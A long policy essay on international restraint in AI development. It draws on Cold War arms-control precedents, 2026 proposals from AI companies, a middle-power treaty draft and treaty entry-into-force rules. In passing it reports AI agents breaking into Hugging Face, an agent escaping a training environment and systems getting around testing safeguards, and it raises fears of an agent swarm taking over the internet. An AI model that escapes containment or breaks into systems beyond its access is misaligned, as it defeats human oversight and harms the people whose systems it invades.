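On November 25, 1969, President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited its research to defense. In this case, one country's restraint led to a treaty that many others joined. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its founders.

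The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, officials blamed bad meat. The convention has no formal inspection process and relies on information that members volunteer. Wasil and colleagues point out that it took defectors to expose the program. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the program who defected in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. The United States had given up its weapons, but it had not shown this in a way that convinced the Soviets.

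The largest exchange came at the end of the Cold War. In August 1991, a failed coup in Moscow raised fears about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its short-range nuclear weapons on land and remove those on its ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The first START treaty, by comparison, had taken nine years to negotiate. By the highest estimates, the two sides took 17,000 weapons out of service.

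Bush and Gorbachev moved so fast partly because they left out verification. Neither side had to declare how many weapons it started with or let inspectors count those it destroyed. The United States has since accused Russia of not completing its cuts, and nobody can settle the dispute without an agreed count. Outside estimates still put Russia's stock of short-range weapons at 1,000 to 2,000.

In each case the country that went first gave up something it could spare. Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons, and by 1991 Bush's generals had little use for nuclear artillery in Europe. Both countries also kept enough long-range nuclear weapons to survive cheating by the other. The Soviet biological program was a grave violation, but the United States remained secure. A secret program that reached superintelligence might leave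 nobody able to retaliate, so these cases support starting with small steps far more than halting AI development and hoping that the rival stops too.

### What could a rival see?

Under GRIT, a first step has to be visible to the other side. But many of the obvious first steps in AI take place inside a company, where a foreign government could not check them itself.

| First step | What a rival could check | What could stay hidden |
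|---|---|---|
| Delay a model's release | That customers cannot use the model | Whether the company has finished it and uses it for research |
| Declare a cap on a training run | That the company or government made the promise | How much compute the run really used |
| Wait before using a new model to build the next | That the company published the rule | Whether its staff or AI agents follow it |
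| Open a data center to inspectors | The number of chips there and, with enough access, what they are doing | Chips at undeclared sites |

A delayed release is the easiest of these to see, but it is weak evidence of restraint because the company may be keeping its best model for itself. A delay could even help the leader by giving rivals less to learn from. Beijing could therefore reasonably see it as secrecy.

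A cap on training matters more and is harder to check. Acting alone, a government could at best make the cap a law, require companies to report their training runs, and publish the results. A foreign intelligence service could then look for signs of cheating, such as a data center much too large for the declared work. But it could not tell from the building whether a company was doing one run above the cap or several smaller ones.

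A data center open to inspection would be more convincing. In the verified pause Gan describes, companies would train models only in audited clusters, but one country could start with a single site and invite its rival to open one too. The United States made a similar offer with its civilian nuclear facilities in the 1960s. Inspectors would learn almost nothing about the country's total computing power from one site, but both governments could test their inspection methods before they had to rely on them.

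How much of its lead a country loses by halting first depends on how long the halt lasts and how quickly its rival advances. In Gan's main example, where a halted leader stays ahead for 12 months, a one-month halt by every company in the leading country would let the follower close about an eighth of the gap at its initial speed. The leader could recover from one such halt if its rival ignored it, but could not stay ahead if it repeated the halt many times, as Osgood wanted.

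Slowing down without halting also has limits. Gan finds that a leader that advances more slowly than its follower could through its own research will eventually fall behind unless it reaches the finish first. Even if it stays ahead, its smaller lead will leave it less time to respond later.

### The proposals of 2026

AI companies and their employees, not governments, made the most prominent proposals of 2026 to slow AI development. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers, who later numbered 1,224, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to pace "the frontier of automated AI development," meaning AI that does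 AI research.

The letter's signers wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down unilaterally, and they did not offer to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported the letter but stressed that the signers wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace of development immediately. Their request does not name China, but it would eventually need Chinese cooperation, since no effort could control the pace of the whole frontier without the second most advanced country.

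Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12. In January, he had considered a slowdown practically impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, says he changed his mind because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

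Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and the United States would coordinate with China on safety. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Puel calls this the first time an AI lab has promised to act unilaterally, though the measures were modest.

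China would get much less from the plan than it would give. Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI." Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

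Xiang's objection identifies a real conflict in the plan. Restrictions on chips would make an American slowdown less risky, because a follower that does less of its own research takes longer to catch up. But China has little reason to see a slowdown as restraint if the United States is also trying to hold China back. Osgood wanted the first mover to keep the ability to retaliate, not to start by punishing the other side. Amodei could answer that the controls were already in place and that lifting them before China had limited anything would remove China's main incentive to bargain. That answer would be stronger if the plan included steps China could take to have the controls relaxed.

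*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) turns the second step into an outline for American legislation. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and the government could block risky training. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

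Anthropic also took some steps on its own. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These are announced, limited steps with dates, much like those in GRIT, but outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic's account of them.

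Amodei expects other companies to copy good practices because recruits and customers prefer companies that have them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This may work in California, but Chinese companies recruit from a largely different pool and answer to a different government. They might copy a safety method that helped them sell their models, but a delay would hurt their sales.

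A waiting period could backfire if China kept racing. Gan tested a rule that makes the leader wait before using new models in its research. The rule lowered the chance of a catastrophe caused by the leader but raised the overall chance of one, because it slowed the leader late in development, when the follower could catch up and have very capable systems too. The size of the effect depends on Gan's illustrative numbers, but the result is still a good reason to make a long waiting period depend on a Chinese response, and to treat a 14-day wait as the kind of step a country can take first without too much risk.

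Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and called this a commitment every frontier lab should make, which would include Chinese labs.

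Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is about 8, and a better model scores lower. A capability limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity. Anyone can calculate the score of a model with downloadable weights, and many of China's best models have them. The leading American companies keep their weights private, so Beijing would have to trust their figures or ask for access. Neither country could check the other's unreleased models.

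Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves out where the first limit would be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called for common measurements and incident reporting between countries, led by the United States, which is closer to something a government could offer Beijing. Altman and Brockman accept in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that countries have a growing security stake in developing the most capable systems, and that stake would make a national limit hard to accept.

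OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause set it back against competitors. It had earlier paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These pauses show that a leading company can pause temporarily and survive, but they were responses to accidents and gave a rival government nothing to match.

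One company's restraint does not amount to its country's, because China sees no slowdown in the United States if Anthropic waits six weeks while its American competitors keep training. Kokotajlo suggests that Washington regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would be much closer to GRIT, because a law would apply to every American company and Beijing could read it. No American administration has made such an offer.

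### Who would gain from slowing down?

President Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a conspiracy that would help China. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Either charge could be true without the other, because a rule might keep out American startups without helping China, or help China a great deal by hurting all American companies equally.

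The first charge is right about a long one-sided halt, and even some critics of the race agree. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, the United States might not be able to control it either.

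These questions weaken the case against small steps. If a month's difference between models matters little, the United States can risk a month's delay to find out whether China will respond. If it matters enormously because superintelligence is close, an uncontrolled race is also at its most dangerous. But that danger would not persuade a government that expects to control superintelligence to stop racing.

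The call for rules is also open to the charge of regulatory capture, since the people asking for them run the companies that would have to follow them. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's September call within a day. Their agreement proves little about their motives, because leading companies might also agree on rules that kept newcomers out. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared, but Nvidia sells chips to all of these companies and benefits if they keep buying.

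Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and the delay to its next model is a real sacrifice. But Anthropic would sacrifice much less if a law imposed the same delay on its competitors, so the delay does not disprove the charge. A better safeguard is to apply the rules only to the largest training runs, which a startup could not afford anyway, and to let someone other than the leading companies set the threshold. A startup that grew large enough to compete with those companies would still face rules that they did not face while growing.

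## How would a treaty that starts without the United States and China work?

Middle powers could start a treaty without waiting for the United States or China to accept any limits. In the example with five states, C, D and E gained no time by giving up superintelligence, because others would have built it first. Their treaty would be useful only for what it let them do to A and B.

The most developed plan of this kind is the middle-power draft, which came out soon after the MIRI draft. Its members would accept a ban on superintelligence and the inspections to enforce it. For these rules, it refers to the articles in which Scher and colleagues restrict training, chips and research. A middle-power coalition would need a different governing body from MIRI's two-country council. The middle-power draft also adds measures against nonmembers, which its drafters hope would eventually bring in both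 leading powers.

### Pressure on nonmembers

Members would first put pressure on nonmembers through trade, by controlling exports of AI hardware and software to them and restricting imports of their AI services. A German hospital that used an American model over the internet, for example, might have to switch to one from a member state. These restrictions would also hurt members, because the best models are American.

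If a nonmember moved on to more dangerous AI research, members would tighten their export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The draft would specify in advance which research would trigger each penalty. In the most extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defense.

The penalties depend on research because the drafters expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. They argue in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that once this happens, the country with the best AI will improve its AI fastest, so its lead can only grow. A coalition that waited for a finished superintelligence would be too late to punish anyone.

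All members would impose each penalty together. If Japan alone restricted sales of chipmaking materials to the United States, the United States could punish Japan until it gave in. If thirty governments did so on the same day, under a rule they had published years before, the United States would have to confront all of them or accept the restriction. A fixed schedule would also make it harder for members to argue that someone else should act first.

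But even if members act together, the target could retaliate against only one of them. Washington could put a tariff on South Korean cars alone, or Beijing could stop selling rare earths only to Japan. To share the cost as the drafters intend, the other members would have to compensate whichever country the target chose. Automatic penalties would also be awkward for the European Union, where sanctions normally need the agreement of all 27 governments. Any one of them could delay the schedule unless the EU had approved every step in advance.

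### When would the treaty take effect?

None of these measures would begin until the members held at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. The drafters chose a level high enough to put real pressure on a leading power but low enough to reach without one. Until then, a government could sign to show it was willing to take part without provoking anyone or paying for sanctions too weak to work. Each government that signed would also show the remaining ones that they would not be acting alone.

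The obvious candidates are rich democracies. The table uses rounded 2025 figures from the IMF and the UN, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | In effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six and the United States | 56% | 13% | No |
| The same six and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
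| The same six, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 32% | 19% | No |
| The same six, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| The EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |

The six rich members easily pass the GDP test but have less than half the population they need. Adding the United States would not close that gap, but adding India would, and India and the EU could start the treaty by themselves. Without India or China, the six would need at least four more countries, because the three most populous candidates, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, would still leave them just short.

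The population test therefore prevents a group of rich countries from starting the treaty and claiming to act for the world. It also makes the treaty depend on governments that have shown little interest in stopping AI. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave five countries rights that it denied to everyone else. A superintelligence treaty could avoid the objection to unequal rights by applying the same limits to every member. Pakistan's warning against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology would be harder to answer, since the middle-power draft would do that.

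A coalition might win over some of these countries by offering them computing power. Participants at a November 2026 summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such pools could suit a halt because a few large shared facilities would be easier for inspectors to monitor than hundreds of private ones, and members could use the chips for anything below the treaty's limits.

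### The tipping point

A coalition with twenty percent of the world economy would probably not be able to stop the United States or China. The drafters expect the coalition to grow, because each new member increases both the disadvantages of staying out and the benefits of joining. They think that at some point either leading power could seriously harm its rival by joining. The rival would then have to join too or be cut off from most of the world.

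Gan's game about a pause can illustrate how this might happen. Suppose the coalition's penalties subtract p points from the score of a leading power that stays outside.

If the United States and China both stay outside the treaty and race, each scores 1.0 − p. If one joined alone, it would pause while the other advanced, and would score 0.6, so joining first is better than racing if p is more than 0.4. The power still outside would then score 3.2 − p by continuing to race and 2.5 by joining, so it would join only if p were more than 0.7.

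If p stayed between 0.4 and 0.7, the coalition would stop one leading power and leave the other racing alone. The drafters could answer that p would leave that range, since penalties would be much heavier once a leading power helped to impose them. If the United States joined, for instance, China would lose access to the American market as well as the European one. That may be right, but the outcome would then depend on how strictly the new member enforced the penalties, and that member would have given up its own AI program before finding out whether they worked.

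These scores treat the two powers alike, but the one that expected to lose the race would have more reason to join first because it would give up less. At present that is more likely to be China. The United States would then have to choose between its lead and its trade with China, Europe and most of Asia. If Washington believed it was a year away from superintelligence, it might well choose to keep its lead, so the drafters want the coalition to form early.

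### Designs led by the United States

Earlier proposals for a coalition mostly ask less of the United States. The exception is *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil. It would ban anyone from developing AI with more than an agreed amount of compute. Its members would also prepare emergency plans, promise to avoid an arms race and negotiate the creation of an international agency to enforce the cap. Miotti and Wasil offered it as a template for world leaders in general. The middle-power draft keeps the idea of a ban and adds a plan in case the most important leaders decline.

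Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) instead proposes that the United States and its allies go first. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and use their control of the chip supply chain to keep nonmembers from undercutting the rules. Countries that stayed outside would lose access to both the chips and the benefits.

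In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed a similar bargain, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would also start with the United States and its allies. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Belfield compares the agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

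O'Keefe's and Belfield's coalitions would have American power behind them from the start, unlike the middle-power draft, but the United States and its allies could keep building more capable AI under supervision. China would very likely see either coalition as containment, much as it saw Amodei's plan. Neither design would prevent a race to superintelligence unless the members later agreed to halt their own AI development.

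### What governments have tried

No government has endorsed the middle-power draft, but in September 2026 leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They had recent incidents in mind, and the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions capable AI systems that got around testing safeguards. Mandatory tests would not limit training, so they would fall short of a ban.

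On November 9, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the signers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller AI companies also signed.

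*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The nine governments on the Dutch list have about 14% of the world's GDP and 4% of its population, so the middle-power draft would still fail both tests if all nine joined.

The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to have a way to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This promise covers more of AI development than anything the United States and China have agreed with each other. But the signers set no shared limit on risk and did not say what would oblige a company to shut down a model. The companies also agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration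 lacked teeth.

The governments promised to work toward common tests, public results and faster warnings after serious incidents, all of which would help a coalition that wanted a ban. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version also call for urgent results on verification, but the Canadian version doesn't use that word. However, the signers' stated aim is advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all," whereas the middle-power draft would stop the most advanced forms of AI.

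Britain hopes to get more countries to agree next year, when it will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should report risks and incidents; independent experts should check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

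Burnham is particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which the middle-power draft would punish. Read strictly, Burnham's first principle would forbid anyone from building a system that people could not stop. But the British government has proposed no limit on training or capabilities, so the compact has the same gap as Xi's principle of human control. Britain's AI Security Institute planned to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

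Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on an analysis by Politico, calls Burnham's plan a "coalition of the willing." The label doesn't quite fit a G20 agreement, because the G20 works by consensus and includes both the United States and China. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who as prime minister used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The large economies had just suffered the same crisis and wanted help, whereas on AI Enikos describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreement within the British government. Since Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Burnham may have to choose between a weak text that everyone signs and a stronger one outside the G20.

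UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the most ambitious deadline when he asked countries, at the end of the summit in Barbados on November 23, to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common ways to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

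Guterres has come closer than the Paris signers to discussing a halt. In September, he said that isolated pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem, and that if AI development should slow down when risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions," according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the proposed framework would manage the risks of frontier AI and contains no ban. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor would have to take up the deadline.

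The summit in Barbados also shows how differently the populous countries may see the problem. Participants supported keeping frontier AI under human control, but in the final statement they mainly asked for more investment in AI in the Global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should have the chance to build AI on its own terms. A coalition that needs a fifth of the world's population would have to persuade such governments that a ban at the frontier would leave them free to build the AI they want.

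### Could middle powers afford to defy Washington?

The main objection to the middle-power draft is that its most likely members depend on the United States. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and most EU states have treaties that give them American military protection. Their companies and governments also rely on American software and data centers. A president who saw the coalition as an attack on the American economy could threaten both the protection and the access to technology.

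Washington could offer a single government a tariff exemption or a better supply of chips in exchange for staying out of the treaty, rather than threatening every government at once. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a great power could attach conditions to its exports and give middle powers exclusive access to its AI in return for resources or manufacturing. China could make similar offers. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* describes the prospect of Chinese-built AI infrastructure that would bring long-term dependence on China.

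The 20% rule makes this tactic more effective. If the six rich members were counting on India to meet it, either leading power could keep the treaty from ever taking effect by winning over the Indian government alone. Members could therefore be easiest to divide before the treaty takes effect, a period that is supposed to carry little burden or risk for them. One drafter conceded that the first version did not address pressure on individual members, and proposed heavy penalties for defectors. Such penalties would help hold the coalition together but make governments more reluctant to join.

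Tom Davidson of Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. He expects American companies to develop superintelligence and make the United States overwhelmingly rich and powerful. But it is unclear whether the United States would beat China, so he thinks democratic middle powers should help it win and use its need for their help as leverage. For instance, Taiwan and the Netherlands could ask for a share of the benefits in return for their part in making chips.

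In the strategy the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager," a middle power allies itself with a leading power and hopes that its protector will still respect its sovereignty after winning the race to superintelligence. Until then, the protector has a reason to keep its promises because it needs the ally's chips, bases or market. Afterward it might need none of them, and the ally would have no way to enforce the deal. The alliance also would not protect the ally if the protector lost control of its superintelligence.

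Davidson's plan is better for a government that thinks alignment will probably succeed and trusts the United States to keep its word. That government could also negotiate technical guarantees while it still had leverage, such as data centers on its own territory. The middle-power draft makes more sense for a government that thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone or leave one country permanently in charge. It would be hard to bribe, because no trade deal could make up for either outcome. The drafters accept that a coalition whose leaders joined for shallower reasons would be easy to break up.

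Many people who advise middle powers recommend neither course. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, proposes "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country develops and uses AI according to its own interests. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues for small partnerships of countries with complementary strengths. Both approaches would make middle powers less dependent on Washington and so better able to join a coalition against its wishes. They would also give those countries AI industries of their own to protect.

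The dependence is mutual, since the United States cannot yet make frontier AI chips without Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. An American threat to cut off AI services would also be less effective against countries that had already decided to restrict them. The United States could still threaten to withdraw military protection, which would most frighten Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories the coalition would need most.

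## Which states should have to ratify before the treaty takes effect?

A treaty's entry-into-force clause determines which governments can keep it from taking effect. If a superintelligence treaty requires ratification by both the United States and China, either can delay it indefinitely for every other state. If it requires neither, members could be bound by limits while the leading powers went on training larger models.

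If a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications, such as 65, from any states, no single state can hold up the rest, and the most willing governments decide when the treaty starts. A count can also put pressure on a hesitant power. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, and Hungary's, the 65th, came in October 1996 and set the starting date at April 29, 1997. The convention had been before the US Senate since 1993, and with the treaty about to start anyway, the Senate approved it five days before that date. But Russia, which had the largest stockpile of chemical weapons, ratified only that November, so the convention did not bind it for the first half a year.

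A named-state condition, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, protects a government from having to disarm while a particular rival isn't bound by the treaty. It also gives every state on the list a veto, including the least willing one. A weighted threshold, like the one in the Paris Agreement, keeps a treaty from taking effect before it covers enough of the problem, but it gives the most power to the states with the largest share of whatever it measures.

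### The test ban that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risks of requiring ratification by a long list of named states. It bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed, but it can take effect only once 44 listed states have ratified it. These are the countries that took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. A country with a reactor had some of the skills and materials for a bomb, so the list covered most of the countries that might one day want to test one.

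The reactor rule also had a political purpose. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing for good while India, Pakistan and Israel, which had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could still test. The rule covered India, Pakistan and Israel without singling them out. India, which wanted the nuclear powers to accept a deadline for disarmament, saw the rule as an attempt to force it into a treaty it had rejected. *30 years later* (2026), by the international physicians' anti-nuclear movement IPPNW, recounts that the negotiators in Geneva needed a consensus and finished in August 1996 without one. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on September 10 by 158 votes to 3. India could keep the treaty from taking effect, and the Assembly approved it knowing that India had refused to sign.

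President Clinton signed the test ban treaty two weeks later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But in 1999 the Senate voted it down by 51 to 48. Opponents doubted that the United States could detect cheating or keep its weapons reliable without tests.

In July 2026, Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), according to *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), a release from CTBTO, the organization preparing to run the treaty. The treaty still cannot take effect because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so.

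| Position | Listed states |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Ratified in 2000, revoked in 2023 | Russia |

Some of these governments are waiting for others to act first. Pakistan has long tied its decision to India's, and Egypt wants Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty first. Even without such links, requiring 44 states to ratify is risky. If each state had a 98% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only 41%. If only two states had to ratify, it would be 96%.

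President Putin revoked Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, arguing that Russia should mirror the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did. If the treaty had been in force, Russia would have had to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events justified its withdrawal. A long delay before a treaty takes effect therefore makes it easier for states that have already ratified to leave.

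Much of the treaty works anyway. In 1996 its signatories set up a preparatory commission and began building a monitoring network, with 321 stations and 16 laboratories planned. The stations detect vibrations in the ground, sea and air, or collect radioactive particles and gases. About 90% of the network is running, and it has detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, including the 2006 test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

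Most nuclear powers have also stopped testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested, most recently North Korea in 2017. The treaty may have helped sustain this restraint, but it can't have started all of it, since three of the five older nuclear powers had stopped before negotiations began.

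The moratoria now look less secure. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which they deny, and IPPNW considers all the signatories compliant. On-site inspections could help settle such a dispute but cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. The monitoring network is also short of money, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

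A superintelligence treaty that was still waiting for ratifications would probably do worse than the test ban has. A seismic station can detect an underground explosion from thousands of miles away, but inspectors may have to enter a data center to learn what its chips are doing. An AI treaty would therefore most need on-site inspections, the part of the test ban that has had to wait for ratification.

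### Slow starts without a veto

A treaty can take years to come into force even if no state has a veto. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires shipowners to treat ballast water, which can carry living things from one port to another. To come into force, it needed ratification by 30 states whose merchant fleets together made up at least 35% of the world's tonnage.

More than 30 states had ratified by 2012, but they had less than 30% of the world's tonnage. Several more joined in November 2015 and brought the total so close to the required 35% that the International Maritime Organization had to check its fleet figures, which showed that the total was still just short. Finland's ratification in September 2016 pushed the total past the threshold, though Finland had only a small fraction of one percent of the world's tonnage. The convention took effect a year later, more than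 13 years after governments adopted it.

Panama had the largest fleet, roughly a sixth of the total, and ratified only after the threshold had been met. It never had a veto, because the other states together had far more than 35%. The convention took effect late because many governments hesitated at the same time, mainly over the cost of the equipment and whether it worked. The dispute over fleet figures would probably recur with AI chips, which are harder to count than ships.

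The Council of Europe's AI convention set a much lower threshold. According to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it sets no limit on training and lets them exempt activities that protect national security.

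By the summer of 2026, the Council of Europe's AI convention did not have the ratifications it needs to take effect. A Dutch government register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but not China. The only ratification listed is the European Union's, on May 15, 2026, and the latest entry is Albania's signature that June. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still lacked all three of the ratifications it needs from members. None of the EU's 27 countries is listed separately, which leaves 19 other members to supply them, 15 of which have signed. Requiring few ratifications prevents any one government from blocking a treaty, but it doesn't make governments ratify quickly.

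### Who could block an AI treaty?

The natural weight for a superintelligence treaty is computing power. Suppose the treaty takes effect once its members have a share T of the world's AI computing power, and one state has a share s. All the other states together have 1 − s, so the state can block the treaty whenever

T > 1 − s.

If the United States had 75% and China 15%, the United States could block any threshold above 25%, because all other countries together would have only 25%. China could block only thresholds above 85%. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch AI's estimates from October 2026.

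| | United States 75%, China 15%, others 10% | United States 72%, China 10%, others 18% |
|---|---|---|
| The United States can block | Above 25% | Above 28% |
| China can block | Above 85% | Above 90% |
| The United States meets the threshold alone | Up to 75% | Up to 72% |
| The United States and China meet it together | Up to 90% | Up to 82% |
| All other countries meet it without them | Up to 10% | Up to 18% |

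With the current figures, ratification by the United States would be both necessary and sufficient to meet a 50% threshold, even though the threshold sounds like a requirement for broad support. China would have good reason to reject such a clause.

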